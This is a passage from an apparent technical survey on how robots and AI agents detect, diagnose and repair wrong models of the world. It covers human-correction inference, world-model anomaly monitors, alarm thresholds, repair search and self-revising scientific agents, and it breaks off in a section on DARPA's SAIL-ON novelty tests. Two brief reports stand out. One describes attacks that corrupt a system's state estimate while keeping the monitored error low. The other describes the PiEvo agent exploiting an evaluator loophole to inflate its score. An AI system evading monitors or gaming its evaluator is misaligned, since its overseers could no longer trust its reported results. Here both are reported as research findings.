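The same comparison can test a robot's model of what a person wants. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee, and its software scores each movement on a few features, such as the cup's height above the table. The software assumes that the person cares about some weighted combination of these features and treats each push on the arm as evidence about the weights. A woman pushes the arm away from her body, but distance from people is not one of the features. Because the push also happens to lower the cup, the software infers that she wants it lower.

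Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, let the robot estimate how well any of its hypotheses explains a push. They model the person as noisily rational, meaning that she usually chooses pushes with a low cost but sometimes errs. If $\theta$ is a set of weights and $C_\theta(u)$ is the cost of push $u$ under those weights, including her effort, the probability of the push is

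$$P(u\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(u)}}{\int e^{-\beta C_\theta(\bar u)}\,d\bar u}.$$

The number $\beta$ controls how strongly she favours pushes with lower costs. If she has only two possible pushes, with costs 1 and 3, she is equally likely to choose either when $\beta=0$, and chooses the lower-cost one 88 per cent of the time when $\beta=1$.

Earlier methods fixed $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it and use it to measure the robot's confidence. If a push makes sense under some set of weights, a high $\beta$ explains it well. If the push looks wasteful under every set of weights, only a low $\beta$ can explain it. Low confidence under all the objectives the robot can represent suggests that the person cares about something those objectives leave out.

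Estimating $\theta$ and $\beta$ together is too slow while someone is pushing the arm, so the researchers use a shortcut. They compare the actual push $u_H$ with the gentlest push $u_H^*$ that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\left(\|u_H\|^2-\|u_H^*\|^2\right)},$$

where $k$ is now the number of dimensions of the push, seven in this example. Suppose a push has a squared size of 10. If the gentlest equivalent has a squared size of 9, the person wasted little effort and $\hat\beta$ is 3.5. If it has a squared size of 3, most of her push went into something that the robot does not measure, and $\hat\beta$ falls to 0.5.

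The robot then revises its weights by

$$\hat\theta'=\hat\theta-\alpha\,w\,\Delta\Phi.$$

Here $\Delta\Phi$ is the change the push made to the known features, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, and $w$ is the estimated probability that those features can explain the push. Earlier methods in effect set $w=1$. When $w$ is close to zero, the robot barely changes its weights.

To find out what values of $\hat\beta$ to expect, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed robot arm once each time it carried a cup along a fixed path. They told each person which feature to correct: the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the cup's angle. Afterwards they varied which features the software included, so the same push could be explicable or inexplicable. Estimated confidence $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher for explicable pushes ($p=0.0017$). Inexplicable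 pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned the wrong thing.

The researchers then ran a user study with 12 people and four tasks, comparing the new method with one that kept $\beta$ fixed. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. Each fault appeared in one task where the robot's features included the one to correct and in one task where they did not. The researchers measured regret, the difference between the features of the robot's path and those of the path participants were trying to teach.

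The new method significantly reduced regret when the relevant feature was missing ($p=0.001$). It made no significant difference when the feature was present, although a study of 12 people could easily miss a small effect. Participants reported less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. That fits the method's design, which protects what the robot already knows but does not teach it the missing feature. Adding the feature is a separate problem of extending a goal.

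*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to whole demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm from start to finish. Twelve people moved a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, following a given instruction. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

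The method worked in the clear cases. When the instruction was to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, an objective the robot could not represent, its confidence was low for every objective it could represent.

Two other cases show how the method can go wrong. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence that those people cared about the laptop, so it missed the misspecification. The opposite error occurred when people had to keep the cup close to the table. The ideal path under the robot's formula drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually. This made their movements look noisy even though the robot had the right feature, and it needed all 12 demonstrations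 to identify the objective clearly.

### World models as anomaly detectors

Robots that learn by reinforcement often train with a world model, a learned model that predicts the observations and rewards that will follow from their actions. Engineers usually discard it after training. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, keep it running as a monitor. At every step the world model predicts the next 16 observations $\hat{x}$. Once those steps have passed, the monitor computes the average error against the real observations $x$:

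$$e_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left|\hat x_{t+i}-x_{t+i}\right|.$$

It does the same for rewards. If the error passes a threshold, the system can trigger a response such as an emergency stop. The method needs no knowledge of the task. It assumes that the same situations are new to both the world model and the robot's policy (the learned rule that chooses its actions), because both were trained on the same data.

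In one simulation, a walking figure fell to its knees when the researchers increased gravity by 50 per cent, and the error rose with each fall. In another, they tripled the gear ratio in a robot arm's elbow while the arm held a ball in place, and the error rose from about 0.4 to 1.0. When they hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick, the error peaked clearly, then returned to its earlier level once the drone regained its balance.

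A threshold is also hard to set. The real drone's world model came from a simulator in which the drone climbed faster than the real one, so the error fluctuated more from the start and one measurement never matched. A threshold suited to the simulator could trigger false alarms on every real flight. Averaging can also hide a change. Domberg and Schildbach could not distinguish some changes from noise in the average error, although individual measurements often showed them clearly. They suggest monitoring measurements separately or in small groups, but each additional monitor can also raise false alarms.

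The more recent *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) accounts for how much error is normal in each situation. It monitors a robotic crane through external cameras, because older machinery may lack sensors and security rules may forbid access to them. Its world model predicts a spread as well as a value, and the monitor divides each error by that spread. The same error therefore counts for less when the load is swinging in a way that is hard to predict precisely than during a steady lift. The system also estimates properties of the crane, such as motor strength, and raises an alarm if those estimates move away from their values in normal runs.

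The researchers tested it on 240 runs with human operators. Of these, 80 were normal, 40 included a collision with the load or its cable, and 120 had a motor that lost some or all of its speed. A normal run counted as correctly classified only if no alarm sounded. With noisy camera data, the system classified runs 26 per cent better than the strongest alternative. With precise motion tracking the advantage was only 3 per cent, so the system's added complexity is useful mainly when the measurements are poor.

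### Inputs unlike the training data

Many robot monitors check for inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the data the system was trained on. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), the robot first performs its task under normal conditions and stores a numerical summary of each camera image. Later, it raises an alarm when the summary of a new image is too far from the closest stored one, for instance because someone has covered the door handle it is reaching for.

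Checking for unusual inputs tests a different property from prediction error. Fog makes a camera image unusual even when the robot's map is correct. An empty riverbank may look like hundreds of others in the training data, even though the map shows a bridge there. Single images are also of little use for detecting failures that build up over time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, gives the example of a robot that stalls or slowly drifts off course. Each observation and action may look ordinary, so the monitor has to examine a longer stretch of the run.

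Designers commonly set the alarm threshold using scores from successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) describes a detector that scores a window of recent observations and actions and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold set this way. Conformal prediction can guarantee a limit on the chance of a false alarm. If a designer records the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and uses the largest of the 19 as the threshold, another successful run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of triggering a false alarm.

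The guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the old ones, so that each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) found that a world model's uncertainty separated normal runs of a real two-armed robot from failures, but acknowledges that its use of conformal prediction violates this condition. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, not how many failures the monitor will miss.

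### Misfits that raise no alarm

A poor fit is harder to detect in an expressive model, because the model can explain almost any data. Bobu and colleagues regard this as perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. With enough possible objectives, one of them will fit any single demonstration, and the remaining error will look like slight human noise. They expect more varied demonstrations to help, since a wrong objective is less likely to explain all of them. A monitor that keeps learning has a similar weakness, because it can learn to classify a fault as normal. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes Check-VLA, a system that avoids this by checking planned actions against a separate world model with fixed parameters.

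Dividing errors by their expected spread prevents alarms about ordinary randomness, but it also hides any pattern that the model treats as randomness. Each flip of the alternating coin misses the fair coin's forecast by exactly one standard deviation, so no single error looks unusual. When a world model becomes less certain in unfamiliar conditions, the expected spread grows, and large errors may not trigger an alarm when the operator most needs one.

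A high misfit score does not show that the model of the world is at fault, so finding the cause takes further evidence. Bobu and colleagues cannot tell whether their robot lacks a feature or has a poor model of how people push it. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that a large error in a robot with a world model may come from a changed environment, a faulty sensor or an attack, and that a small error does not prove the system is safe. The survey describes attacks trained to corrupt a system's estimate of its state while keeping the monitored error low.

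### Responding to an alarm

Because failures are usually rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 deliveries a day and ten go wrong. A detector that flags 90 per cent of failures and 5 per cent of normal deliveries raises nine genuine alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are genuine. Staff who clear 50 false alarms a day may stop checking each one closely.

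Requiring two detectors to agree reduces this problem. If both had the same error rates and erred independently, they would agree on about eight of the ten failures and raise two or three false alarms. Accepting an alarm from either one would catch nearly all ten failures but raise about 97 false alarms. Real detectors are not independent, which can help. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a test for unusual observations with a test for unusually uncertain actions. Requiring both still predicted 91 per cent of failures, so each test alone must have caught at least that many. The paper recommends accepting an alarm from either test when a failure could injure someone or damage expensive equipment.

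The right trade-off depends on what each error costs. Let $q$ be the probability that an alarm is genuine, $L$ the loss from carrying on when it is, and $c$ the cost of a needless stop. If stopping prevents the loss, it is worthwhile when

$$qL>(1-q)c.$$

If losing a delivery robot is as bad as 1,000 minutes of delay and a needless stop takes five minutes, stopping makes sense whenever $q$ is above about 0.5 per cent. The fleet should therefore stop on every alarm, even though 85 per cent of them are false.

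Stopping is sometimes dangerous. A quadcopter, for example, cannot switch off its motors in the air. *Towards Safe World Models* argues that every monitored signal needs its own response, such as taking another observation, slowing down, replanning, switching to a backup controller or stopping. The backup should not depend on the same camera or model as the part that failed, or one fault could disable both. Designers can also set higher thresholds for more disruptive responses. With the CUSUM settings above, a robot could slow down at 3 and stop at 6. It would then slow down needlessly about once every 59 readings, but stop needlessly only about once every 1,300. A robot can also be too cautious. If it turns back at the first odd reading, it never collects the second view that would show whether the bridge is gone.

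A robot that is unsure what a person wants can ask. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task should stop and ask for clarification when its confidence is low under every objective. For a robot that works close to someone and receives occasional corrections, they say it may be appropriate to discard any correction it cannot explain and carry on. Discarding a correction is risky when the feature missing from the robot's model concerns safety. If the woman with the coffee cup pushes the arm away from her body and the robot discards the correction, the arm returns to its old path as soon as she lets go.

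## Working out which assumption failed and repairing it

An alarm shows that a prediction failed, but a prediction depends on several assumptions. When the delivery robot's camera shows open water instead of a footbridge, the error could be in the map, the robot's estimate of its position, or the camera.

The Duhem–Quine thesis holds that an observation can contradict a group of assumptions together, but never one alone. Chu and colleagues use it to explain why it is hard to identify which part caused an error in a system with many parts. An engineer can often make an error disappear by adjusting a part that works. For example, if the robot shifts its position estimate 50 metres upstream, to a stretch that never had a bridge, the image matches the map again.

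Many robot failures give few clues to their cause. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) examined programs that language models wrote for robots. After two rounds of feedback, program bugs fell from 3 per cent of failures to none, while badly placed objects rose from 31 to 39 per cent and running out of steps rose from 8 to 14 per cent. Failures of these last two kinds mostly produce no error message, so someone has to work out the cause from what happened during the run.

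A failure can also have several causes. In *Robot Action Diagnosis and Experience Correction by Falsifying Parameterised Execution Models* (2021), a robot failed in 84 of 100 attempts to grasp a handle, and the researchers counted 163 causes, almost two per failure. Their diagnosis program could recognise that the robot had reached for a point too far from the handle only if its model contained a relation for that distance.

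### A robot that keeps dropping an object

Chu and colleagues sketch a case in which a robot repeatedly drops an object although its planner predicts success. They describe their cases as "constructive illustrations, not reports of deployed system behavior". In this one, they consider a single cause, a model that underestimates friction. An overestimate would make more sense, because a robot that expects too little friction grips too hard. If we add two more possible causes and some invented numbers, the case shows how a test can separate causes.

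Suppose a robot squeezes an object between two fingers, each pressing with force $N$. If the friction coefficient is $\mu$, the grip can hold a weight of up to $2\mu N$. In the robot's model, $\mu$ is 0.5 and the object weighs 5 newtons, about half a kilogram. Each finger presses with 6 newtons, which should hold a weight of up to 6 newtons, but the object falls.

The true coefficient of friction may be only 0.4, in which case the grip can hold 4.8 newtons. The object may weigh 7 newtons. Or the grip sensor may read 2 newtons too high, so that the fingers squeeze with only 4 newtons. Trying the same grip again would not show which explanation is right, because the object would drop again under all three.

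A better test takes a few seconds. The robot reads the grip sensor with its fingers open, grips the object at a reading of 12 newtons and lifts it a centimetre. It reads the weight from a force sensor in its wrist, then loosens its grip until the object starts to slip. The readings, in newtons, would be:

| Faulty assumption | Grip sensor, fingers open | Weight at the wrist | Grip sensor at slip |
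|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Friction is 0.4 | 0 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Object weighs 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Grip sensor reads 2 too high | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Each fault gives a different row, although the slip reading alone would not distinguish a heavy object from a faulty grip sensor.

The test has assumptions of its own, including that the wrist sensor works. If friction is 0.4 and the wrist sensor reads 2 newtons too high, the robot gets readings of 0, 7 and 6.25. These match no row, so the list of possible explanations is incomplete. But if friction is about 0.36, the same wrist fault gives 0, 7 and 7, and the robot wrongly concludes that the object is heavy. Weighing something of known weight would expose the mistake.

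Robots can also learn from examples to identify why an attempt failed. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a model that assigns a probability to each of three causes after a failed attempt: the fingers touched the wrong part of the object, the grip slipped, or the planning after the grasp was poor. Like the table, the model can choose only among the causes on its list.

### Repair as a search

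Once a system has a suspect, it still has to choose a repair. It can generate candidate models $m'$, score how badly each one fits the data $D$, and add a penalty for how far the candidate departs from the current model $m$:

$$m^*=\arg\min_{m'}\;\big[\text{misfit}(m',D)+\text{cost}(m\to m')\big].$$

Before adopting the winning model, the system runs a regression test to check that the new model still handles cases the old one got right. In Chu and colleagues' sketch, the system itself corrects its friction estimate, adds a short squeeze before each grasp to measure friction, and creates a test with five materials. It then replays simulated kitchen tasks to check that grasping has not become worse for other materials.

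Suppose the robot has measured a friction of 0.5 on five dry glasses and then starts to handle wet ones, where friction is 0.2. It can keep its model, change its single friction value to the average of its measurements, or add wetness as a new variable. Let the misfit be the sum of squared errors divided by 0.02, which suits measurements with a standard deviation of 0.1. Let changing the value cost 2 and adding a variable cost 11. The total scores, where lower is better, are:

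| Wet glasses so far | Keep the model | Change the value | Add wetness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 18.0 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

The robot ignores a single odd reading, adjusts a number in its model after two, and changes the model's structure after four. With this measure of misfit, a penalty of 11 for changing the structure acts like prior odds of one in 60,000 for that change.

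Small changes are usually better because they preserve more of what the system has learned and are easier to check and undo. A model that can change in any way can also fit almost any accident in the data. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a robot swapping two blocks. The blue block slipped onto the table, although the robot's controller had recorded the movement as complete. The system changed only its belief that it was holding the blue block, kept the pink block marked as placed, and finished the job with the other arm.

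In *SOLVE* (2026), a robot's language-model agent lacked this restraint and kept revising its notes for 20 extra rounds. It could keep at most ten notes per task, and once it reached that limit, it mostly replaced general lessons with accounts of the latest attempt. Its performance stopped improving and fluctuated.

Preferring small changes leads to the wrong repair when the model's structure is wrong. After three wet glasses, the robot in the example adopts a friction of about 0.39, which is wrong for every glass. It grips dry glasses harder than necessary and still drops wet ones. A regression test on the dry glasses would reveal the mistake, because their misfit rises from 0 to 3.2, whereas adding wetness to the model as a variable leaves it at 0.

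However, old data are a fair test only if the world has stayed the same. A map without the footbridge contradicts every crossing the robot recorded before Sunday, so a strict regression test would reject the correct repair. If the world may have changed, the system has to date its records and test the new model only on those that should still apply.

### Correcting a robot's commands with a frozen world model

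*ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits the search to one kind of fault. The robot plans with a frozen world model, whose parameters no longer change and which assumes that the robot carries out each command exactly. A slipped joint or a badly calibrated axis can distort every command in the same way, which the paper calls an actuation shift.

ACTUS compares what the camera sees with what the world model predicts for different distortions. Let $r_t$ be the difference between the actual and predicted observation at step $t$, and $\delta$ the unknown distortion. For small distortions,

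$$r_t\approx J_t\,\delta+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $J_t$ describes how the prediction would move if the distortion changed slightly, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the world model's own error. ACTUS then works in four steps:

1. To detect a shift, it keeps only the part of $r_t$ that a distortion could have produced, adds this up over time, and raises an alarm when the total is too large for normal runs.
2. It estimates $\delta$ by finding the distortion that best explains the observations so far.
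3. It attributes the fault to the component of $\delta$ that is largest after scaling each one by how precisely the data determine it.
4. It compensates by applying the reverse distortion to each command. If the arm moves only 80 per cent as far as it should, a command to move 10 centimetres becomes 12.5.

The first step discards most of the error because a fault is easier to detect when measured only in the direction it is known to affect. Suppose $r_t$ contains 100 numbers, each with normal noise of variance 1, and a fault moves it by 3 units in a known direction. The fault raises the total squared error from an average of 100 to 109, but even without a fault that total has a standard deviation of about 14. In the known direction alone, the fault shifts the error by three standard deviations. Total error can even fall when a fault makes the robot move less, because smaller movements are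 easier to predict.

The researchers tested ACTUS on simulated tasks with unannounced faults. In PushT the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and in Cube it manipulates cubes. The figures are the percentages of attempts that succeeded:

| | PushT | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 87.3 | 52.0 |
| Fault, no correction | 65.0 | 37.8 |
| Best of five methods that adapt the model during use | 67.3 | 39.1 |
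| ACTUS | 86.2 | 43.2 |
| Correction with the true fault, from the same moment | 86.4 | 44.0 |

ACTUS did almost as well as a planner given the true fault. The remaining loss on Cube came mainly from the delay before the correction began and from limits on the size of command the robot could accept. Four of the five adaptation methods did worse than no correction on both tasks. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that these methods may have repaired the wrong assumption by changing the world model to compensate for an actuator error.

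In separate tests of attribution, ACTUS identified the main component of the fault in 22 of 24 cases on PushT, 22 of 24 on a navigation task and 15 of 16 on Cube. When the researchers let ACTUS correct commands from the start instead of waiting for the alarm, it gained less than one point on faulty Cube runs but lost 7.5 on normal ones, because it compensated for faults that did not exist.

The researchers also put a 10-degree offset in the base joint of a real robot arm, and the joint sensors did not register it. Using the wrist camera, ACTUS estimated a rotation of 10.1 degrees. Correcting for it cut the typical error in reaching a target from 36–38 millimetres to 3.0–5.5 millimetres, about as much as the arm varies when it repeats a movement.

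The main simulation results pool data from 50 attempts that share the same fault, so they apply better to a fleet than to a single robot. A single robot achieved 86 per cent of the possible gain on Cube within 16 attempts.

ACTUS can repair only a narrow range of faults. For movements in a plane, it can represent rotation, uniform or uneven scaling, and shear, which slants the movement. For movements in space, it can represent rotation and scaling along each axis. It can flag other disturbances when the leftover error is large, but it cannot repair them. It would not help a robot that is handling an unexpectedly heavy object or using an out-of-date map. The method also treats any error that looks like a distorted command as an actuator fault, so if a knocked camera made movements look rotated, ACTUS might apply the wrong repair.

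### Revising a causal model through experiments

In science, an agent often cannot list the possible faults in advance. In *EvoSCM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) let a language model propose changes to structural causal models. A structural causal model consists of variables, arrows that show which variables affect which others, and an equation for each effect. It can also include factors that nobody observes directly.

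EvoSCM keeps several rival causal models at once, six in the full version. In each round, the agent chooses an experiment for which their predictions differ most, much as the robot chose a test lift over another ordinary grasp. It records each prediction before running the experiment. Then the language model describes the pattern of errors in words and edits each causal model to account for it.

An edit can change a parameter, an equation, an arrow or a hidden factor. The agent uses the smallest set of edits that accounts for the errors, and it changes arrows or hidden factors only when changing parameters and equations is not enough. It then checks each revised model against the results of all earlier experiments and discards any that contradict the results.

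One simulated world had a force that weakened with distance according to an unfamiliar law. By round 9, the agent had modelled the force as inversely proportional to distance. This model overestimated the force at medium range, so by round 30 the agent had added a factor that weakened the force further. Errors remained at very short range until round 59, when the agent replaced the distance in the equation with a version that never reaches zero. Adjusting the strength of the force in the original model could not have produced either correction.

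Zhao and colleagues compared EvoSCM with a standard agent and four other methods for improving agents, using the same language model and experimental budget in each field. In 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, EvoSCM with GPT-5.5 succeeded on 56 per cent of first attempts, compared with 7 per cent for the standard agent and 11 per cent for the best competing method. In 45 simulated gene networks, EvoSCM with GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the whole network 77 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for the standard agent and 34 per cent for the best competing method. EvoSCM also had the highest hit rate on all 14 materials-design tasks, though on the hardest ones only 5 per cent of its materials met the targets.

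The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Their explanation score measures how well the agent described the underlying physics:

| Version | Explanation score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full EvoSCM | 75.1 |
| Free rewriting instead of structured edits | 70.7 |
| One causal model instead of six | 63.3 |
| Hypotheses in ordinary text | 48.2 |
| Random experiments | 47.5 |

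Choosing informative experiments and stating hypotheses in a testable form mattered far more than restricting how the agent edited its hypotheses, so the evidence here for small, structured edits is fairly weak.

An explicit causal model is also easy to pass to another AI model. When Zhao and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen3.6 model a causal model developed with GPT-5.6 Sol, its explanation score rose from 31 to 74 per cent. All of these tests used simulators, and Zhao and colleagues say the approach has yet to be tried with noisy observations or expensive experiments. Checking a model against all past evidence would also cause problems in a world whose laws change.

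### Recording why a belief changed

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP), a record-keeping system for scientific agents. HEP requires the agent to enter each hypothesis in a register with the probability it assigns. The agent can change that probability only by attaching evidence and certifying that the evidence is sound. It may mark a hypothesis as supported if the probability is 0.8 or above, or as refuted if it is 0.2 or below. It can also shelve a hypothesis that it cannot test further. The register keeps every earlier entry, so a person can see which result changed a belief.

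The researchers asked agents to explain which crystal structures a particular computer model of atomic forces favours. In one case, the agent gave a plausible electronic explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It refined the explanation and gave the new version a probability of 0.58, but lowered that to 0.18 after further tests. These failures led the agent to an exception that became part of its final rule. In every task, the agent checked its final rule by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined.

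Takahara and Mizoguchi compared HEP with an agent that made and revised plans. They ran each three times with the same language model and scientific tools. The planning agent spent 83 per cent of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With HEP, the agent updated its beliefs after new evidence 78 per cent of the time. This comparison measures whether the agent made its reasoning explicit, which HEP required and the planning prompt did not. It does not show that HEP led to more accurate conclusions.

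The protocol also depends on the agent's judgement, because the agent chooses its probabilities instead of calculating them from the data, and it certifies its own evidence. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended below 0.5. Either the agent was confident only when it should have been, or it did not test the hypotheses it favoured hard enough. Hypotheses that it formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for "supported".

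Weaker language models made less use of the system. GPT-5.5 produced about 15 hypotheses per run and settled all of them. GPT-4.1 produced four, and in one run it never attached its results to any of them. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that automatic checks or a separate auditor could certify the agent's evidence, which the agent now certifies itself.

### When the evidence is wrong

The main objection to self-revising systems is that they can learn the wrong lesson from an anomaly. A system that changes its model whenever a prediction fails can change it because of noise, a broken instrument or false evidence from an attacker. A bad revision can do lasting damage because the system uses the revised model to interpret all later evidence.

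In *TRIAGE-PIEVO*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2026) build on PiEvo, an earlier agent that revises its scientific principles when results depart from its predictions. They point out that a faulty instrument and a real discovery can produce exactly the same anomaly score. The right threshold for revision depends on how harmful each error would be, as it does when deciding whether to stop a robot after an alarm. If a wrong revision is 19 times as harmful as a missed discovery, the agent should revise only when the probability of a real discovery is above 95 per cent.

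The agent does not know this probability, so Triage-PiEvo puts each anomaly through a series of checks:

1. It repeats the measurement with the same instrument or evaluator. If the results agree, the anomaly can influence which experiments the agent tries next.
2. It repeats the measurement with a different instrument. Agreement allows the agent to adopt a new principle provisionally.
3. It tests the principle on new cases with an independent evaluator. The agent accepts the principle only after at least two results support it and none contradict it.

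The agent can follow up a surprising result almost at once, without yet believing the explanation. If an independent test later contradicts the principle, the agent withdraws it and everything derived from it.

The researchers tested the checks in 96 conditions where they added random noise, made one instrument consistently wrong, or used an evaluator that failed on unfamiliar inputs. PiEvo and a version of Triage-PiEvo without the checks accepted the bad evidence every time, while the full Triage-PiEvo never did. In another 144 trials with real effects hidden in the data, Triage-PiEvo found all the effects and PiEvo found 83 per cent.

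In another test, the evaluator that scored the agents had a loophole. PiEvo exploited it to earn an apparent score of 0.89, but its true score was 0.44. Triage-PiEvo had a lower apparent score, 0.75, but a higher true score, 0.64. When the researchers reversed the objective at round 17, Triage-PiEvo withdrew its old principle in the next round and came within 5 per cent of the new best result by round 23.

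These perfect scores show only that the checks stop the kinds of error they were built to stop. As the researchers acknowledge, the scores follow from the fixed logic of the checks. Random noise fails the repeat check, a fault in one instrument fails the comparison with another, and an effect that does not generalise fails on new cases. The hidden effects were also large enough to pass reliably.

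Results on ordinary benchmark tasks are more informative. On these tasks, 4.8 per cent of the system's revisions were false, and it found 92.4 per cent of real effects. The share of false revisions rose to 34.5 per cent without the tests on new cases, and to 45.8 per cent when a repeat on the same instrument counted as independent evidence. Requiring three supporting results instead of two did not reduce false revisions, and it lowered the share of real effects found to 71.8 per cent.

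The checks also helped other agents. When the researchers added them to Claude Code, a coding agent, the rate at which it accepted false evidence fell from 29.4 to 9.6 per cent. Asking the agent to review its own work reduced the rate only to 26.8 per cent. The checks increased the running time by about half.

It is less clear how much the checks improve scientific results when the evidence is mostly sound. Across four design problems and three language models, the best solutions from Triage-PiEvo averaged 80 to 83 per cent of a published reference score, compared with 63 to 70 per cent for PiEvo, but Triage-PiEvo also searches more widely. In a shorter test that separated the two changes, the checks helped only when combined with the wider search. PiEvo scored 64.8 per cent on its own, 60.6 with the checks, 62.7 with the wider search, and 66.0 with both.

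None of these tests included an attacker who knew how the checks worked. The system relies on its designers to say which instruments are independent, and an attacker who controlled both the second instrument and the final evaluator could pass every check. Making the agent withdraw a true principle might be even easier, since one contradictory result is enough. Even without an attacker, if each test had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly contradicting a true principle, the agent would have a 63 per cent chance of withdrawing it within 100 tests.

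Li, Pu and colleagues treat a missed discovery as a delay, but outside the laboratory, waiting for stronger evidence can also be dangerous. A robot whose map still shows a missing bridge could end up in the river. The robot can likewise separate acting on an anomaly from accepting an explanation for it. It should stop as soon as the bridge appears to be missing, but delete the bridge from its map only after a second sensor or another robot confirms that it is gone.

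## Tests in simulated worlds whose rules change without warning

Developers who build a self-revising system often design its tests too, so they know which faults it will meet. Triage-PiEvo's perfect scores had this weakness. DARPA's Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023, separated the two jobs. Some teams built agents, other teams invented changes to simulated worlds, and the agent builders did not know what the changes would be.

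DARPA's announcement *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019) quotes programme manager Ted Senator on a game of chess whose rules change halfway through. The board might grow, or rooks might start to move like bishops. He asked whether an AI system could work out what had changed and adapt to it.

### What counts as a novelty

SAIL-ON defines novelty relative to an agent. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a novelty as something that violates an implicit or explicit assumption in the agent's model of the external world, including other agents. A larger chessboard is therefore a novelty for a program that assumes eight columns, but perhaps not for one that counts the columns before every move.

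The programme sorted novelties into eight types. The chess examples come from *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), which opens a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. It reviews the programme and reports no new experiment.

| Type | What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without a will of their own | The board has more columns |
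| Agents | Other players | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | How other players behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| Interactions | How things affect each other | Capturing a piece costs the agent a piece too |
| Rules (later "environment") | Conditions that apply to everything | All pieces move forward a square every three turns |
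| Goals | What other players aim for | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Changes that no player directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Some of these changes need not affect play at all. An opponent who thinks for longer can still make the same moves.

### Trials and scores

Each agent first learns the normal version of its world. A trial then begins with more normal games, until the evaluators introduce, without warning, one change that lasts for the rest of the trial. A baseline agent, which cannot adapt, goes through the same trial. The worlds included Monopoly, Angry Birds, Minecraft and CartPole, a standard problem in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. By the end of the programme, every agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three worlds and a military simulation.

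Evaluators count a change as correctly detected if the agent's first alarm comes after it. They also record the share of trials with a false alarm and the delay between the change and a correct alarm.

Two ratios measure how well an agent performs after the change. If $P_\alpha$ is the agent's score, such as the share of games it wins, and $P_\beta$ is the baseline's score, then

$$\text{NRP}=\frac{P_{\alpha,\text{after}}}{P_{\beta,\text{before}}},\qquad \text{PTI}=\frac{P_{\alpha,\text{after}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{after}}+P_{\beta,\text{after}}}.$$

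Novelty reaction performance (NRP) compares the agent's performance with the baseline agent's performance before the change. Performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two agents after the change, and is 0.5 when they do equally well.

Both ratios favour an agent that was already good at the game. Suppose the baseline wins 60 per cent of games before a change and 30 per cent after it. An agent that falls from 60 to 48 per cent has an NRP of 0.8 and a PTI of 0.62. An agent that falls from 80 to 60 per cent scores higher on both, with an NRP of 1.0 and a PTI of 0.67, although it lost a larger share of its wins. Evaluators therefore also calculate PTI for the first and last tenths of the period after the change. A rise from the first tenth to the last is better evidence of adaptation, because an agent that is only stronger tends to keep the same lead throughout.

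### A Monopoly agent that noticed more and won less

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that plays Monopoly. The agent looks one move ahead and scores the resulting position by adding four amounts: the value of its unmortgaged property, the rent it expects to gain or lose over the next five turns, the rent over five laps of the board, and the potential of its most promising colour set.

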